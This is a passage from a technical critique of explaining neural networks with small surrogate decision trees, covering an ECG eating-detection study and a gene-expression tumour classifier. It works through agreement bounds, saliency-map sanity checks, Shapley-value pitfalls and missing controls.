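All the scores in the experiment compare a tree's answers with the labels technicians gave the samples. The network affects Equation 11 only through the ranking. Zhang and colleagues describe no step in which the network's outputs replace the labels, so the trees seem to have learned to detect eating rather than copy the network. Zhang and colleagues do not report the trees' fidelity to the network.

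The rankings are compared on the assumption that a more accurate tree is better at turning the network's evidence into something valid and readable. This assumption can fail badly. For example, a tree given the volunteers' meal times would be almost perfectly accurate but would show nothing about how the network uses an ECG.

The accuracies of two models limit how often they can agree. Suppose the network gets 74 of 100 samples right and a tree gets 72 right. They agree on at most 98 samples, which happens when their mistakes overlap as much as possible, so that both get 72 right and 26 wrong. They agree on at least 46, which happens when the tree's 28 mistakes all fall on samples that the network gets right, leaving only 46 that both get right and none that both get wrong.

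The general rule takes a few lines. Let a and b be the two accuracies and x the share of samples that both models get right. The network alone is right on a − x and the tree alone on b − x, which leaves 1 − a − b + x where both are wrong. With only two classes, two wrong answers must be the same answer. So

agreement = x + (1 − a − b + x) = 1 − a − b + 2x

The overlap x can't be larger than the smaller of the two accuracies. It also can't be less than a + b − 1, or less than zero. Putting these extremes into the formula gives

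|a + b − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) derives the same limits for how often two decision makers are right or wrong together. It also gives the overlap expected if their mistakes are independent, ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The table applies both formulas to the eating network, first with a hypothetical tree at 72% accuracy and then with one at 68%, the top of the published range for single trees.

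| Tree's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if mistakes are independent | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 46.4% | 60.7% | 97.6% |
| 68% | 42.4% | 58.8% | 93.6% |

The published accuracies are therefore compatible with a tree that matches the network's output on almost every sample and with one that differs from it on more than half. The network's published results for each class imply that it classifies about 61% of samples as "eating", so even a program that always outputs "eating", with no tests, would fall within this range.

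The upper limit is somewhat useful because it means that a tree with 68% accuracy must differ from the network on at least 6.4% of samples, however its builders choose the attributes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) makes the general point that two classifiers with very different accuracies can't be highly consistent. Here the accuracy gap is small enough that the tree and the network could be highly consistent, but they may not be.

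### Where the agreement probably lies

The lower limits are unlikely to occur in practice, because some samples are hard for every model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied a pool of similarly accurate models that predict whether a person will reoffend. Two random models from the pool gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from every model. The models' mistakes largely overlapped, and most disagreements were about people close to the dividing line between the two predictions.

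Results on medical images were more mixed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five kinds of image, including X-rays and breast ultrasound. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In almost all cases their accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, yet the share of images on which at least one copy's prediction differed from the others' ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound. Any single pair of copies would differ less often, because an image counts even if only one of the 50 predictions is different.

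Lockfisch and colleagues also describe a rule of thumb that two separately trained copies of a network disagree on about as many cases as either gets wrong. It holds when the networks are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. If it holds for the eating network, retraining it from a different starting point would change about 26% of its answers. With a fidelity of 75%, the tree would then be about as close to the network as a second copy would be.

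The eating trees might well do worse than that. In both studies, the models being compared had the same inputs, whereas a tree receives a few summary numbers and the network receives a whole grid of comparisons. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but their overlap with human mistakes was close to chance in two of the experiments. A tree and a network are also different kinds of model, so high agreement between two networks is not strong evidence that a tree would agree with a network.

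To remove the influence of accuracy, Geirhos and colleagues use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when the tree and the network agree only as often as they would if their mistakes were independent, and 1 when they agree on every sample. If the hypothetical tree with 72% accuracy agreed with the network on 80% of samples, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.607) / (1 − 0.607) = 0.49. A fidelity of 80% would therefore be only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

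Zhang and colleagues could easily measure all of this. They already have the network's prediction for every test sample and would only need to count how often the tree's prediction matches it. They could also train the trees on the network's predictions and use fidelity as the score ρ in Equation 11, so that the search would look for the small tree that best copies the network.

### A missing control for the ranking

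The experiment also does not establish how much the saliency scores contributed. All five rankings came from saliency maps, so the comparisons show which map gave the better ranking, but not whether any map beat a method that ignores the network.

The simplest control would be a random ranking, which might do surprisingly well. Of the 120 pairs, 29 contain ST or TP, the two sections that dominate the published list. A random draw of 13 pairs would include about three of these on average, and at least one 98% of the time. The tree builder would then find the useful pairs by itself, since it picks each test by entropy. Zhang and colleagues could repeat the experiment with, say, 100 random rankings and check whether the saliency ranking beats nearly all of them.

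A stronger control would rank the attributes by information gain, which needs the labels but no network. If this ranking gave equally accurate trees, anyone who only wanted a small eating detector could skip the network. Saliency scores could still be better for explaining the network, but showing this would require trees with higher fidelity to it. A third ranking, by section length, would test the concern that longer sections accumulate higher scores.

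The researchers also did not test the trees on readers. They deserve credit for asking their technicians, who preferred trees. But the paper does not report how many technicians preferred them, or whether any could use a printed tree to predict the network's answer or spot a mistake.

### Samples from the same people

The random split by sample may make the trees, as well as the network, look better than they are. A single 24-hour recording contains 8,640 ten-second samples, so one person can supply many of them. Andršová, Hnatkova and colleagues (2020), in *Heart Rate Dependency and Inter-Lead Variability*, took 796,620 such samples from 639 healthy people, or about 1,250 each. If the eating data had as many samples per person, they would come from about 120 people, and a random split would put roughly 1,120 of each person's samples in the training set and 125 in the test set.

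A tree can exploit this without learning anything about digestion. For example, if 80% of the samples from a volunteer with an unusually tall T wave were labelled "eating", a couple of tests on the height of the trace would single out that volunteer's samples, and the answer "eating" would be right for 80% of them. The same rule would be useless for a new patient. Taller trees can hold more such rules, so the split could distort the comparison between tree heights as well as the scores.

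The remedy is to keep all of a person's samples on the same side of the split. The researchers also have 29,557 samples from snacks, which they did not use in these experiments. They have labelled only some of them, because earlier studies of eating all concerned regular meals. Only one technician labelled each of these samples. The labelled samples could still give some idea of whether rules learned from regular meals also work for snacks, but they come from the same volunteers, so they can't replace a test on new people.

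### The fit with earlier studies of meals

Zhang and colleagues say their ranking fits earlier research on the QT interval. One of the papers they cite is *Shortening of the QT Interval After Food* (Taubel, Wong and colleagues, 2012), which studied 55 healthy people both fasted and fed. *Evaluation of clinical cardiac safety of zilurgisertib* puts the usual shortening of the corrected interval at 5 to 10 milliseconds, with the largest effect two to four hours after a meal.

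A later study fits the ranking of ST even better. Täubel, Ferber and colleagues (2019), in *The Cardiovascular Effects of a Meal*, measured parts of the QT interval separately in 32 people after a carbohydrate-rich breakfast. The part from the end of the QRS complex to the peak of the T wave was shorter for four hours. The QRS complex and the second half of the T wave were slightly longer, for an hour at most. The part that shortened is nearly the same as the section that the eating study calls ST, which ranks second, while the second half of the T wave ranks tenth. This supports the claim that the saliency map located the effect more precisely than naming the whole QT interval would.

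But another study that Zhang and colleagues cite, *QTc changes after meal intake* (2014), complicates the argument. Researchers recorded 176 women and 176 men before and after lunch and dinner. The corrected QT interval shortened after lunch, by 2.9 milliseconds in women and 0.8 in men, but lengthened after dinner, by 4.7 and 3.5. Heart rate rose after both meals, by 11.0 beats a minute in women and 9.9 in men after lunch, and by 6.8 and 4.5 after dinner. A faster pulse was therefore the more consistent sign of a meal, and it fits TP's first place better than a change in the QT interval does.

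These studies also don't match the printed single-section tree because they measured how long parts of the heartbeat last, whereas the tree's thresholds look more like heights of the trace. Height could still be a valid sign of eating. Zeng, Wen and colleagues, in *Influence of social exposure on eating-related heart rate changes*, cite earlier research in which food markedly changed the size and shape of the T wave. These T-wave changes would be a better comparison for the printed rules than the QT interval.

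Zeng and colleagues tried to detect eating from the pulse alone. They recorded 14 people before and during meals and measured, for each 400-second stretch, the average time between beats and how often that time kept shrinking for more than six beats in a row. A simple classifier using these two measures recognised 82% of the eating stretches and 79% of the others. The result isn't directly comparable with the eating network's, because the study was small, each stretch was 40 times as long, and the training data included other recordings of the person being tested. Zhang's group published no figure for their own initial test of heart rate and its variability. A tree restricted to those two attributes, on the same samples and at the same heights, would show how much the ranked waves add to the pulse.

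## Whether a high saliency score earns an attribute a place in the tree

Choosing a tree's attributes by saliency score assumes that the score reflects what the network used and that the highest-scoring attributes work well together as a small set. Either assumption can fail without the other. An accurate map can rank two copies of the same measurement at the top. A map that has little to do with the network can still pick out useful attributes, because many measurements of a heartbeat or a scan carry overlapping information.

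### Scrambling the network

Researchers often judged early saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the methods more strictly by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change too.

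Randomising the network's layers changed the maps made from plain gradients and the Grad-CAM maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained network.

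Two other methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The maps from the randomised network ranked the pixels much as the originals did when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost at once when they included the signs. A ranking built from these methods could therefore depend heavily on whether it uses signed scores or their absolute values.

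This test can rule a method out, but passing it proves little, because a method that drew a new random pattern for every new set of weights would also pass. A method that fails may still be useful to doctors. *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) compared maps with the lesions that eye specialists had marked on retinal images, and Guided Backpropagation did consistently well. Lesions often have visible edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector may find them whatever the network does.

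### How averaging can mislead Grad-CAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place because it averages gradients over each feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells holding 4 and 1, with gradients of −1 and 3, and the network's last step is a weighted sum. The first cell contributes −4 to the class score and the second contributes 3. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM scores the cells 4 and 1, giving the higher saliency to the cell that lowered the class score.

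HiResCAM, their alternative, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives −4 and 3. They proved that it matches each location's contribution exactly for networks that end in a single fully connected layer (one weighted sum over all the cells), so they could use it to check Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM differed from it for all 20 kinds of object they tested, with an average distance ranging from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, where 0 would be a perfect match. In two chest CT examples, the network had used the lungs to detect lung abnormalities, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

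People tended to prefer the less accurate Grad-CAM maps to HiResCAM maps. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, and for most kinds of object the workers found the Grad-CAM map more focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of answers rated the Grad-CAM map as more focused and 26% chose the HiResCAM map.

The error disappears in networks that average each final feature map into one number before the last layer, because every cell in a map then has the same gradient. The eating study's base model is a ResNet, and ResNets normally end this way. If the eating network kept that ending, Grad-CAM doesn't make this error at the last convolutional layer. But Zhang and colleagues averaged the maps from all layers, and Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't cover the earlier layers.

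### Removing the top scores, or keeping only those

Another test blanks out the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on partly blanked pictures, which can itself lower accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network was right 76.68% of the time on intact pictures and 0.5% of the time after a random 90% of each picture was blanked. A new network trained on the blanked pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

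They therefore retrained the network from scratch every time they removed pixels, five times for each setting. They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top-scored pixels. The figures below are for ImageNet.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after removing the top 90% (lower is better) | Accuracy after keeping only the top 10% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
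| Edge filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Plain gradients | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

The three basic methods looked worse than chance in the removal test, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for many copies of a picture, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of those gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

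The keeping test almost reverses the order. In this table, Guided Backpropagation kept the most accuracy, and VarGrad did worse than randomly chosen pixels. On the other two image datasets, VarGrad did better than random pixels but worse than integrated gradients.

Hooker and colleagues trusted the removal test more because it separated the methods more clearly. But the keeping test is closer to how a small tree is built, since an attribute limit leaves the builder with only the top few attributes. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses this kind of test for time series. It masks all but the top-ranked time points and retrains four kinds of network on what remains.

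Redundancy is a likely reason for the reversal. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to mark whole objects, so removing their top pixels left little to recognise. But neighbouring pixels repeat each other, so a tenth of the picture can carry more information when it is spread over a wider area. Blanking may also explain part of the difference, because a model can infer the answer from the outline of a blanked region.

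Retraining also changes the test so that it measures whether the information was in the removed pixels. The original network may have relied on only some of that information. Hooker and colleagues warn that a decision stump, a tree with a single split, leaves out most of the attributes, so when attributes repeat one another, researchers have to recalculate the importance scores after every retraining. The same caution probably applies to the slightly taller trees that clinicians would read.

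### Recent tests on heart recordings

The early experiments used photographs, and researchers have since repeated some of them on ECGs. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 saliency methods on networks for nine ECG classes, such as atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block. For each class, they trained ten copies of the network on the same 871,273 recordings, with different random starting weights.

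The same method often gave noticeably different maps for two copies of the same network. For most methods, the average correlation between the maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad had the highest average, at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, had the lowest, at 0.29. Results for Grad-CAM alone varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the copies, since they can learn to rely on different parts of the beat. Either way, an attribute ranking from one network may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues trained a network in each of their ten rounds, so they could compare ten rankings without further training.

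Arends and colleagues also scrambled the weights of one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. All the maps lost most of their resemblance to the originals within three steps, and Grad-CAM's correlation fell to nearly zero, as it should. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some resemblance even when every weight was random. Grad-CAM has now passed this test on both photographs and ECGs, but plain gradients did worse than in 2018.

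In heart recordings, saliency scores can also favour the tallest part of the signal, the spike of the QRS complex, because several methods multiply the gradient by the input. Gumpfer and colleagues compared 13 methods, not including Grad-CAM, and found that scores from integrated gradients had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the height of the trace. According to the guidelines, the relevant part of the signal for ischaemia is the ST segment, which is nearly flat. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, assigned 4.6% of its score to this segment. A version that uses only the sign of the signal, not its height, assigned 63.8%.

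Both maps explain the same network, so at least one must be badly misleading about it. The first version had looked excellent on right bundle branch block, with 97.0% of its score in the region that the guidelines specify, but that region is the tall QRS complex. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than a random map on at least one of the four conditions. These figures measure agreement with medical guidelines, and a network could in principle be accurate without relying on the features in them.

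Other results are more favourable. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* used Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on a network that recognises irregular heart rhythms. Removing the 20% of the signal with the highest scores cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, while removing a random 20% cut it by 12.4%. Putting back only the top 30% restored 91.3% of the original confidence. This is good evidence that the scores were better than chance, but weaker evidence of how much better. The QRS complex, the main spike of a heartbeat, held 61.4% of the total score, and removing it may lower the network's confidence simply because the resulting signal is unusual. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found that two methods, ScoreCAM and XRAI, were good at retaining the important regions of brain scans and chest X-rays, although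 random masks sometimes beat established methods.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that faithfulness scores depend on the size of the blanked patches, on what replaces them, and on whether the researcher tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the predicted probability that a heartbeat was "at risk". With Guided Backpropagation, the median score was 0.698 for at-risk beats that the network flagged and −0.092 for those it missed. One of the study's two networks seemed to have more faithful maps, but the advantage disappeared on the 20 beats that both had classified correctly. A saliency method that scores well on confident, correct predictions may therefore score poorly on doubtful ones.

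### A correct ranking that picks the wrong pair

Now suppose the scores are perfect. In an invented example, a network takes three yes-or-no attributes, coded as 1 and 0. A is a coin toss, A′ is an exact copy of A, and B is a separate coin toss. The network computes A + A′ + 0.9B and outputs "yes" if the result is 0.9 or more.

| A and A′ | B | Network's score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
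| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | Yes |

The gradients are the weights, 1, 1 and 0.9, so A and A′ rank first and B comes last. With an attribute limit of two, the tree builder gets A and A′. When A is 1, the tree can answer "yes" and always match the network. When A is 0, the network's answer depends on B, which the tree can't test, so either answer matches the network in half of those cases. The tree's fidelity is therefore 75%, the same as that of a tree with no tests that always answers "yes". A tree that tests A and then B agrees with the network every time.

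The tree builder can't correct this by itself. After a split on A, A′ adds no information and the next split should be on B, but B isn't on the list. Raising the attribute limit to three would solve the problem here, but ten copies of A would require a limit of eleven. Exact copies are rare in medicine, but near-copies are common. For example, the top three pairs in the eating study's ranking all come from the same two sections of the heartbeat.

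Other importance scores treat the three attributes differently:

| Score | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the network | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Information gain from a first test | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Share of outputs that change if its values are shuffled | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

Information gain can't separate these attributes, because each is equally informative alone. A permutation test, which shuffles one attribute at a time, finds the right pair by ranking B first and one of the copies second. But duplicates can fool permutation tests too. If a network took a majority vote among three copies of A, shuffling any one of them would never change the output, so all three would score zero even though together they determine it.

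### When neither attribute helps alone

The opposite problem arises when two attributes are useful only in combination. Suppose A and B are again separate coin tosses, and a network outputs "yes" if exactly one of them is 1 (a rule called exclusive-or). Half the outputs are "yes", and splitting on A leaves two groups that are still half "yes" and half "no", so the information gain is zero. The same is true of B.

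An irrelevant third attribute, C, also has a gain of zero. In a real sample, chance makes these gains slightly unequal, and C may have the largest. A tree of height 2 that tests A and then B is always right, but one that begins with C has only one test left on each branch, so it can do no better than guess.

Saliency scores can do better than entropy here. One way for a network to compute this rule is A + B − 2AB, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The gradient for A is 1 − 2B, so it is 1 when B is 0 and −1 when B is 1. Its average over all cases is zero, the same as C's. But if the researcher drops the signs before averaging, A and B each score 1 and C still scores 0. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores, which also removes the signs, improved all three of their basic methods.

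However, supplying the right pair may not be enough. If the program stops when no test has a positive gain, it will produce no tree from A and B. To build one, it must either use a first test with no positive gain or optimise the whole tree at once.

### Shapley values

Shapley values are one attempt to give credit for combinations. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to attributes, first choose a value V(S) for every set S, such as the best fidelity that a tree can reach using only the attributes in S. Then add the attributes one at a time in some order and credit each with the improvement it brings. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

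φⱼ = (1/p!) Σ [V(attributes before j, plus j) − V(attributes before j)]

There are p attributes and therefore p! orders, and the sum runs over all of them.

In the exclusive-or example, a tree with neither A nor B has a fidelity of 50%. Adding one of them changes nothing, and then adding the other raises fidelity to 100%. Each is added after the other in half of the orders, so each gets 25 percentage points, and C gets none. In the duplicate example, B gets 16.7 points and each copy of A gets 4.2, so the top two are B and one copy of A. Ranking attributes by Shapley values based on fidelity would therefore select the right pair in both cases.

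The choice of V matters a great deal. The popular SHAP method usually explains a model's output for a single case, not how well a set of attributes performs. If we apply it to the network's score in the duplicate example and vary each input independently, the average size of the Shapley value is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for A′ and 0.45 for B, so the two copies again rank first. According to *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026), researchers who use SHAP to select attributes typically rank them by this average size and then apply a cut-off.

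Even with a good V, the axioms behind Shapley values can conflict with the purpose of selection. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four axioms. The scores must add up to the total value (efficiency), attributes that contribute equally must score equally (symmetry), an attribute that never contributes must score zero (null), and the scores for a sum of two value functions must be the sums of the separate scores (linearity). *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) accepts that these axioms give the method a solid theoretical basis, but uses toy counterexamples to argue that they can work against feature selection.

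In another invented example, suppose that A has four identical copies and that knowing any one of them raises fidelity by 12 points, while B and C each add 4 points whatever else is known. Because Shapley values satisfy symmetry and efficiency, the four copies split the 12 points equally and get 3 each. B and C get 4 each and rank first. A tree limited to two attributes therefore uses B and C and gains 8 points, although A and B would have gained 16. Here the Shapley values give duplicates too few places in the tree, which is the opposite of the error caused by the weights in the earlier network.

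Shapley values divide credit fairly among all attributes, which makes sense when people share winnings, but a tree needs a set of attributes that work well together. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why an attribute's importance in a statistical model should depend on every possible submodel. For a tree limited to four attributes, most of those submodels are irrelevant because they contain more than four. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that features irrelevant to a prediction can receive higher Shapley values than relevant ones.

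Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, proved a more general limit. N attributes form 2ᴺ possible sets, each with its own value, but an importance score summarizes those values in only N numbers. For any score that obeys the linearity axiom and ranks more than three attributes, there is a pair of sets for which no rule based on the scores can reliably tell which is better. In the worst case, such a rule does no better than chance. The proof doesn't show that such pairs are common, so a Shapley ranking may still work well on a particular data set.

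### Choosing a set instead of a ranking

The simplest remedy is to remove correlated attributes before applying the limit. A researcher could go down the ranking and skip any attribute whose correlation with one already chosen exceeds, say, 0.9. In the duplicate example, this would drop A′ and leave A and B.

A filter that keeps only one of two correlated attributes can lose useful information, because the small difference between them sometimes matters. For example, two intervals in a heartbeat may both lengthen as the heart slows, while a disease lengthens only one. A cardiologist would want to compare the two intervals, but can't do so if the filter has removed one.

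Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average in the Shapley formula with the minimum. Their example is a chain in which X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise. Once X₃ is known, the other two add nothing, but the ordinary Shapley values are all positive (0.33, 0.83 and 1.83). The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only X₃ stays.

This works well for the chain but would fail on both earlier puzzles. When A is duplicated, each copy adds nothing once the other is known, so both would score zero and the tree would be left with B. In the exclusive-or case, A and B each add nothing alone, so the tree would lose both. Zheng and Raskutti's proof assumes that an attribute that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger one, and exclusive-or breaks that assumption.

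A more direct approach is to train a small tree on the network's outputs for each of many sets of attributes and keep the set whose tree has the highest fidelity. Adding one attribute at a time is quick but can miss exclusive-or, where no single attribute improves on a guess. Trying every pair avoids this. The eating study's 120 candidates form 7,140 pairs, which is manageable, but they also form 280,840 sets of three and about 8.2 million sets of four.

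The saliency ranking could shorten the search. The 15 top-ranked attributes form only 1,940 sets of one to four, so a researcher could test every set. An attribute ranked 12th would then have the same chance of entering the tree as the one ranked first. Li and colleagues also optimise the set directly, although they explain the predictions of trees, not neural networks. The ranking they derived from this search did significantly better than Shapley-type scores on both removal and insertion tests.

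The researcher should then measure the selected tree's fidelity on samples not used in the search. Even perfect fidelity would not show which attributes the network used. In the duplicate example, a tree that uses A and B always matches the network, and so does a tree that uses A′ and B, but neither shows that the network added A and A′ together.

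## A gene-expression network explained through its top-ranked genes

A researcher could test every pair of the eating study's 120 candidate attributes. A table of 20,531 genes contains about 211 million pairs, so a small tree built from gene data depends much more on a good ranking.

*Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets* (Karim, Shajalal and colleagues, 2022) ranks features by a network's own attention weights. It predates the ECG study and appeared at a conference in 2023. The main data set records gene expression (how active each gene is) in samples from 33 types of tumour. The paper also uses three smaller data sets: Wi-Fi signals for locating a phone indoors (523 attributes), symptoms for a health-advice chatbot (123) and map data for predicting forest type (54).

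### From genes to attention weights

The network is a convolutional autoencoder with a classifier attached. The autoencoder's encoder compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers, called latent features, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the input from them. Karim and colleagues trained the network to rebuild the input and predict the tumour type at the same time, so the latent features had to keep information useful for both. For the gene data, they recommend compressing the input to about 5% to 7% of its original size, or roughly 1,000 to 1,400 latent features.

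An attention layer then multiplies each latent feature by a weight that depends on the sample. If z is the list of latent features, the weights are

softmax(Wz + b)

where W is a square table of learned numbers, b is a list of learned numbers, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer does this several times in parallel and averages the results. After training, Karim and colleagues rank the features by softmax(diag(W)), which uses only the numbers on the diagonal of W.

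The formulas suggest that this ranking can differ from the attention the network actually pays. Suppose there are two latent features, both equal to 1, with b = 0 and

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row for feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row for feature 2 | 3 | 0 |

The scores Wz are 1 and 3, so feature 2 gets 88% of the attention. But the diagonal entries of W are 1 and 0, so the ranking puts feature 1 first with 73%. The diagonal shows only how strongly each feature's value raises its own weight.

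A larger gap is that Karim and colleagues' equations don't convert the scores for latent features into scores for single genes, although the surrogate needs a list of genes. The method they adapted applies attention to the input itself, which gives one score per input attribute. They applied it to the latent layer instead, where each score belongs to a mixture of genes.

They then check the ranking with a sensitivity analysis, changing one feature at a time and measuring how much the prediction error changes. To save computing time, they do this only for the top k features. The check can therefore expose a useless gene on the list but can't find a useful one that the ranking left out.

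Other studies give some support to using attention to rank attributes. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) describes a network for very wide tables that applies attention directly to the input attributes. On artificial data with a few known informative attributes, its attention scores identified them about as well as a random forest's importance scores. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) compared a ranking based on attention combined across a network's layers with one based on gradients. The two shared several of their top six attributes, but the correlation between the full rankings was close to zero. Trees limited to a few attributes might therefore look similar under either ranking, while larger trees could differ considerably.

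### What the larger models gain

Karim and colleagues gave the top k features to three kinds of surrogate: a single decision tree, a random forest, and XGBoost, which builds its forest one tree at a time, as LightGBM did in the eating study. They report the following fidelity on test data, averaged over five runs:

| Data set | Single tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor location | 86.16% | 89.27% | 90.25% |
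| Health advice | 88.35% | 90.11% | 91.38% |
| Forest type | 90.23% | 93.15% | 94.36% |
| Gene expression | 91.27% | 92.25% | 93.45% |

XGBoost gained between 2.2 and 4.1 percentage points over the single tree. The smallest gain was on the gene data, where disagreements fell from 8.7% to 6.6%. The standard deviations were 1.42 and 1.25 points, so even this gain is probably real, but it is modest given that XGBoost replaces one flowchart with a large collection of trees.

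A later version of the paper, *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for high-dimensional Datasets* (2024), argues that a reader can extract the best single trees from a forest. But Breiman's experiments showed that the forest's score doesn't apply to a tree extracted from it.

It is also doubtful whether the table measures agreement with the network. The 2024 version defines fidelity as the share of cases in which a list of rules gives the same output as the surrogate tree that the researchers extracted the rules from. By that definition, the rules matched the tree in 91.27% of cases, and the tree's agreement with the network is unknown. A complete list of the tree's paths would match it every time, but the researchers discard rules that cover too few cases or are too often wrong, which could explain why the figures are below 100%.

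The 2024 version gives the same fidelity figures but labels the XGBoost column "ERT", for extremely randomised trees, which is a different algorithm. Two algorithms are very unlikely to produce identical averages and standard deviations on four data sets, so it is unclear which one the figures describe.

### A second measure of agreement

For agreement between the surrogate and the network, Karim and colleagues use R², a measure from statistics:

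R² = 1 − Σ(surrogate's prediction − network's prediction)² / Σ(network's prediction − its average)²

It is 1 when the predictions are identical. Single trees scored between 86.2% and 90.3%, and XGBoost between 91.4% and 94.3%. On the gene data, the single tree scored 88.3% and XGBoost 93.3%.

R² suits quantities such as blood pressure, but tumour types have no natural order. If R² was calculated from numbered types, the result would depend on the numbering. Suppose a network assigns ten patients each to types 1, 2 and 3, and the surrogate assigns three of the type 1 patients to a different type. If it assigns them to type 2, R² is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. If it assigns them to type 3, R² is 1 − 12/20 = 0.40. The two models match on 90% of patients in both cases. Calculating R² from the predicted probabilities would avoid this problem, but the papers do not specify whether they used labels or probabilities.

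Some of the values may also be copying errors. In the 2024 version, three of the twelve R² values match the fidelity values for the same surrogate and data set to two decimal places, and their standard deviations match too. Different formulas would rarely give such matches.

### Agreement without copying

Karim and colleagues trained the surrogates on the true labels, as their Algorithm 1 specifies. They consider this a form of distillation, in which a simple "student" model learns from a complex "teacher", but they pass on the list of important features instead of the teacher's predictions. As with the eating trees, the surrogate's choice of attributes comes from the network, but its training doesn't reward it for repeating the network's mistakes.

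A surrogate can still agree with the network very often if both are accurate. On the gene data, the network's average recall, the share of each tumour type's samples that it recognised, was 94.42%. If this average weights each type by its number of samples, it is also the network's accuracy. A surrogate that always gave the true diagnosis would then agree with the network on 94.42% of samples without reproducing any of its errors, and that is higher than any fidelity score in the table for the gene data. By the formula used for the eating trees, any two models that are each right 94% of the time must agree on at least 88% of samples.

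A more informative test would use only the samples that the network gets wrong. With 33 possible answers, two unrelated models should seldom give the same wrong one, except for tumours that resemble each other. If the tree repeated most of the network's errors, that would be good evidence that it had captured how the network classifies samples. A tree trained on the diagnoses, with the same number of randomly chosen genes, would show how many of these errors come from tumours being hard to tell apart.

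As with the eating trees, training on the network's outputs would be an easy change. Vidal and Ferry note that this works even with programs that search for the best possible tree. Karim and colleagues themselves warn that a surrogate may fail to capture a complex model and may mislead its users, for example in healthcare.

In the paper's example of an explanation for a single patient, XGBoost gives a sample a 55% probability of being colon cancer and a 29% probability of being breast cancer. The gene TFAP2A contributes 29 percentage points to the colon cancer prediction, so the paper predicts that removing it would lower that probability to 26% and change the answer to breast cancer. This explains XGBoost's decision, but the network might have relied on other genes. The 26% also comes from subtraction, and rerunning XGBoost without the gene could give a different result.

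### The missing k and the missing random genes

Neither version's main text gives the value of k. A clinician therefore can't tell whether the 91.27% came from ten genes or a thousand.

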